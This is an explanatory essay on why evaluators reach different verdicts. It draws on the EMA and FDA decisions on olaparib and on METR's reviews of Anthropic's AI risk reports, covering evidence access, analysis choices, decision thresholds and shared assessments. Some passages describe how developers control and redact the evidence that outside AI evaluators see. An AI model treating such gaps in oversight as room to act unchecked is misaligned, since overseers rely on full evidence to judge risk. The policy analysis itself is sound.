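METR had been more critical of the same part of an earlier report, from February. That report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models automating research was very low, but the reviewers in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not think it adequately supported this conclusion.

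PROpel and the METR reviews suggest four reasons why bodies disagree: they see different evidence, analyse it differently, apply different criteria for believing a result, or weigh the consequences of being wrong differently. A shared standard could greatly reduce some of these differences but have very little effect on others.

### Access to evidence

The EMA decided before the final survival data existed. At the last data cut-off available to it, 40% of patients had died, and the hazard ratio for death was based on fewer deaths than the one the FDA saw five months later. New evidence from outside the trial had also appeared by then. In December 2022, a month after the EMA's opinion, the FDA narrowed the approvals of two similar drugs for ovarian cancer because they might harm the survival of patients without BRCA mutations.

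The later data probably explain only a small part of the split. The overall hazard ratio for death changed only from 0.83 to 0.81, and the EMA already had the unfavourable figure of 1.10 for patients without an HRR mutation on the tissue test. The EMA noticed this warning sign and chose to wait for more data while the drug was on the market.

AI evaluators face larger gaps in access, because the company being assessed usually controls the evidence. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and kept the right to make redactions. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic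 redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, saying they could help other developers move faster. Readers who want to check METR's judgement therefore have less evidence than METR had.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices, and Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled. Its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

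Two bodies can apply the same criteria correctly and still reach different verdicts on a subgroup because they saw different evidence. A body that saw only the first test of refusals in Hausa would give the weakness a low credibility rating, and a body that also saw the planned retest would give it a high one. A standard for sharing results could fix this, but a standard for interpreting them can't. The sharing standard would cover item-level results, the dates when people saw them, and a list of every subgroup anybody examined. If a company can't publish some of this, it could show the same confidential file to every body that has to reach a verdict.

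### Choice of analysis

Skilled analysts often get different answers from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, almost triple the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans. No two teams chose the same sequence of analysis steps, and on average about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

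Those projects each used a single dataset, which might have been unusually ambiguous. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had independent analysts reanalyse 100 published studies. The reanalyses reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate. Most of those that reached a different conclusion found no effect or no clear answer, and only about 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

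The gap between 74% and 34% arises because different estimates can support the same conclusion. Suppose three analysts estimate a model's shortfall in Hausa at 7, 9 and 12 percentage points. All three would conclude that the model is weaker in Hausa, but if a regulator acts only on shortfalls of 10 points or more, only the third estimate would lead to action. Bodies that base verdicts on whether an estimate crosses a threshold should therefore expect more disagreement than the 74% suggests.

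Even at that rate, two analysts working independently on each study could often disagree. Both might reach the original conclusion in as few as 55% of studies (0.74²). That share would be higher if the disagreements were concentrated in a few difficult studies, which seems likely.

None of these studies involved AI evaluations. Benchmark data are often simpler, but evaluators still choose how to treat refusals, broken answers, clustered items and automated judges' errors. In an earlier example, counting refusals differently moved one model from 13 points ahead to 9 points behind.

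In PROpel, the hazard ratio for death in patients without a known BRCA mutation was 0.92 under one grouping and 1.06 under another. The EMA's report mostly counted a patient as having no mutation if at least one test was negative and neither was positive, which left 18 patients with unknown status. The FDA's stricter rule left 284 undetermined. Both rules are defensible, and a shared plan would have had to specify one or require both.

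The FDA thought the trial should have tested patients for BRCA mutations at the start and planned an analysis around the result. It called the failure to do so a significant design flaw that other companies had avoided. Such a plan would have fixed the groups before anyone knew which grouping favoured the drug. Fresh tissue samples might also have resolved many of the undetermined cases.

But planning would not have supplied enough patients. With equal groups, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is about 2/√*d*, where *d* is the number of deaths. The FDA's interval for patients with two negative tests corresponds to about 210 deaths. For an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.81,

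*d* = (2.8 × 2 / ln 0.81)² ≈ 706.

Even if the two agencies had agreed on a perfect plan, they would still have had to decide about these patients using data with less than a third of the deaths needed.

A workable rule for AI evaluations is that each body runs one agreed analysis and then adds any others it prefers. If two bodies disagree after running the agreed analysis, readers know that the arithmetic isn't the cause. If a body's own analysis gives a different result from the agreed one, readers can see the difference and the body has to explain it.

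### Criteria for believing a result

The agencies had much the same facts about what AstraZeneca had planned but gave them different weight. The EMA treated the lack of correction for multiplicity as a reason for caution about every result by mutation status, including the favourable ones. The FDA thought evidence from outside the trial made up for the lack of a plan.

That outside evidence strongly supported a difference between patients with and without BRCA mutations, but it was more mixed on whether patients without mutations benefit at all. In the briefing's comparison of prostate cancer trials, one company had stopped enrolling patients without HRR mutations because the drug seemed futile for them. In TALAPRO-2, the related drug talazoparib reduced the rate of cancer growth or death by 31% in patients without HRR mutations. An earlier and smaller olaparib trial, Study 8, had shown similar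 effects regardless of HRR status, but that status was unknown for 61% of patients. The FDA's later analysis by BRCA status suggested possible harm to patients without a BRCA mutation.

With a shared checklist such as ICEMAN, both agencies would have answered the same questions. Their answers might still have differed, because anyone judging whether earlier evidence agrees must choose which trials count and what they have to agree about. The choice of checklist also matters. In the treprostinil trial, one finding scored above the midpoint on one tool and below it on another.

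The EMA also accepted a post hoc subgroup result when it was reassuring. Some of the men in PROpel had symptoms or cancer in their internal organs and had not yet received the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, so abiraterone alone may have been a weak comparison treatment for them. An unplanned analysis found a hazard ratio of 0.62 for cancer growth or death in this group, and the EMA took it as a sign of benefit. The EMA therefore used a post hoc analysis to support including patients, while the FDA used one to exclude patients. A shared standard could at least require the same scrutiny whether a result is reassuring or worrying. In a safety evaluation, that would mean requiring as much evidence to conclude that a safeguard works in Hausa as to conclude that it fails.

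### What each body loses by being wrong

Two bodies can agree about the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both are deciding whether to delay a model's release until the developer has fixed a possible safeguard failure in one language, and both put the chance that the failure is real at 30%. One body counts a miss (releasing a model with a real weakness) as nine times worse than a false alarm (delaying a sound one), so it delays the release. The other counts the two errors as equally bad, so it allows the release.

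Let *p* be the probability that the weakness is real, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting costs *F* if the weakness is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Not acting costs *M* if the weakness is real, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is better when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

A body with *M* = 9 and *F* = 1 should act above 10%, and a body with *M* = *F* = 1 should act above 50%. At 30%, the first delays the release and the second allows it, and neither has made a mistake about the evidence.

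The two bodies would agree only if new evidence moved the probability that the weakness is real below 10% or above 50%. For the body that treats both kinds of error as equally bad to act, the evidence would have to be at least 2.3 times as likely with a real weakness as without one. For the more cautious body to allow the release, the evidence would have to be at least 3.9 times as likely without a real weakness as with one.

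An easy retest can make the disagreement matter much less. Suppose that a retest would settle the question, that it counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, where a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and that the model stays unreleased in the meantime.

| Expected cost at a 30% chance | Delay for a fix | Release now | Retest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body that counts a miss as nine times worse | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
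| Body that weighs the errors equally | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both bodies now prefer the retest. Real retests are less decisive than this one, but AI evaluators can often run them within days, an option drug regulators rarely have. In PROpel, the EMA's nearest equivalent was to accept the drug and require the final survival data later. That made sense if the EMA thought patients would lose more by waiting than by taking a drug that might not help them.

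Neither drug regulator published a ratio like nine to one, so nobody can say exactly how much of their disagreement came from weighing the consequences differently. The FDA emphasized side effects and accepted that the drug delays growth by a few months, which suggests that a large part of the disagreement did.

A standard could require two bodies to give misses the same weight relative to false alarms, but that would set policy rather than improve the statistics. A body that screens models for help with biological weapons has good reason to weigh misses more heavily than a body that checks a translation tool. A standard can reasonably require each body to publish the probability at which it acts on a finding. Companies and other bodies could then see whether a disagreement is about the evidence or about what to do with it.

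### Sharing the evidence review

The European Union already separates reviewing the evidence on a medicine from deciding whether to pay for it. Countries used to review the evidence separately. Under Regulation 2021/2282, they have shared one review, called a joint clinical assessment, for new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, since January 2025. Medicines for rare diseases follow in 2028, and all other newly licensed medicines in 2030. The assessment runs alongside the EMA's review of whether to license the drug, and the report is due within 30 days of the licence. Each country then uses the report when it decides whether its health system should pay for the drug.

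Each country first states which patients it wants to know about, which existing treatments the new drug should be compared with and which outcomes matter. The manufacturer then submits one set of evidence for the whole EU. Assessors from the member countries write a report on how large the drug's effects are and how certain the evidence is.

The regulation bars the report from judging the drug's overall value. Countries must give the report due consideration, but each decides for itself what value the drug adds, what its price should be and whether to pay for it. A country with a tight budget and few patients can accept every hazard ratio in the report and still turn down a drug that its neighbour buys.

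This arrangement would suit AI evaluation. Several bodies could jointly commission one file on a model, containing item-level results, the agreed analysis, the number of subgroups examined and a credibility rating for each finding. Each body would then apply its own threshold and publish its own verdict. Existing guidance covers parts of such a file but not how to interpret a subgroup finding, so the bodies would first have to agree on that.

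In a joint assessment, every country can ask for its own patient groups and comparisons, so one report may contain a great many of them, and some results will look striking by chance. The EU has separate guidance on how these assessments should report multiplicity, subgroups and post hoc analyses. Joint assessments of AI would have the same problem and need similar guidance, particularly if each country asked for results in its own languages.

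The European system also can't show that sharing evidence makes verdicts agree, because it is not designed to produce agreement. Its likely benefits are less duplicated work and clearer reasons for the disagreements that remain.

### The case against uniformity

If all evaluation bodies follow the same rule, they all make the same mistake when the rule is wrong. If a standard required evaluators to compare confidence intervals by eye, they would all miss the same real differences, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

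If three bodies test a model independently and each has a 20% chance of missing a real weakness, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A shared standard could cut each body's chance of a miss to 10% but make them all miss the same weaknesses. The chance that all three miss a weakness would then rise to 10%, even though each body had improved.

The comparison reverses for false alarms. If each body independently has a 5% chance of reporting a weakness that isn't there, the chance that at least one will is 14%. With a fully shared method, it stays at 5%. Independence is therefore most valuable where a miss is much worse than a false alarm and a retest can correct the extra false alarms, as in most safety evaluations. It is less attractive where a false alarm can't easily be reversed, as with a public accusation that a hiring tool discriminates.

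Both calculations exaggerate how independent separate bodies are. Three bodies that all rely on a developer's test results share any error in those results, whether or not they share a standard. The benefit of separate readings depends on at least one body collecting its own data, or at least writing its own code. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. A team that writes its own code may expose such an error, whereas rerunning the original code would reproduce it.

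Separate readings did help in the cases above. The FDA's mistaken statement about planned HRR analyses conflicts with the list of subgroups in the EMA's report, so anyone comparing the two documents could have caught it. In its reviews, METR told the public that the low-risk verdict it shared with Anthropic rested on weaker support than Anthropic's report implied. And because the two drug agencies worked separately, doctors can read a careful argument for each side of a question that the trial was too small to answer.

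Disagreement also causes problems. A developer can quote the more favourable verdict or seek out the body with the most lenient method. Patients with the same tumour got different access to olaparib depending on where they lived, and at least one of the two policies was probably worse for them. A single worldwide rule would have put them all under the same policy, though, and nobody knew in 2023 which of the two was right.

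The case for uniformity is strongest for rules that apply before anyone interprets a result, such as what developers disclose, which subgroups they make large enough to study, and how evaluators record the analyses they ran. Errors in those rules are also easier to notice, because complete records let an outsider try another method. The case is weaker for a single method of analysis, and weakest for a single threshold for action. Bodies that adopt a common analysis can keep some of the protection that independent analysis provides by paying a separate team to analyse the same data without seeing the common result, and publishing both analyses.
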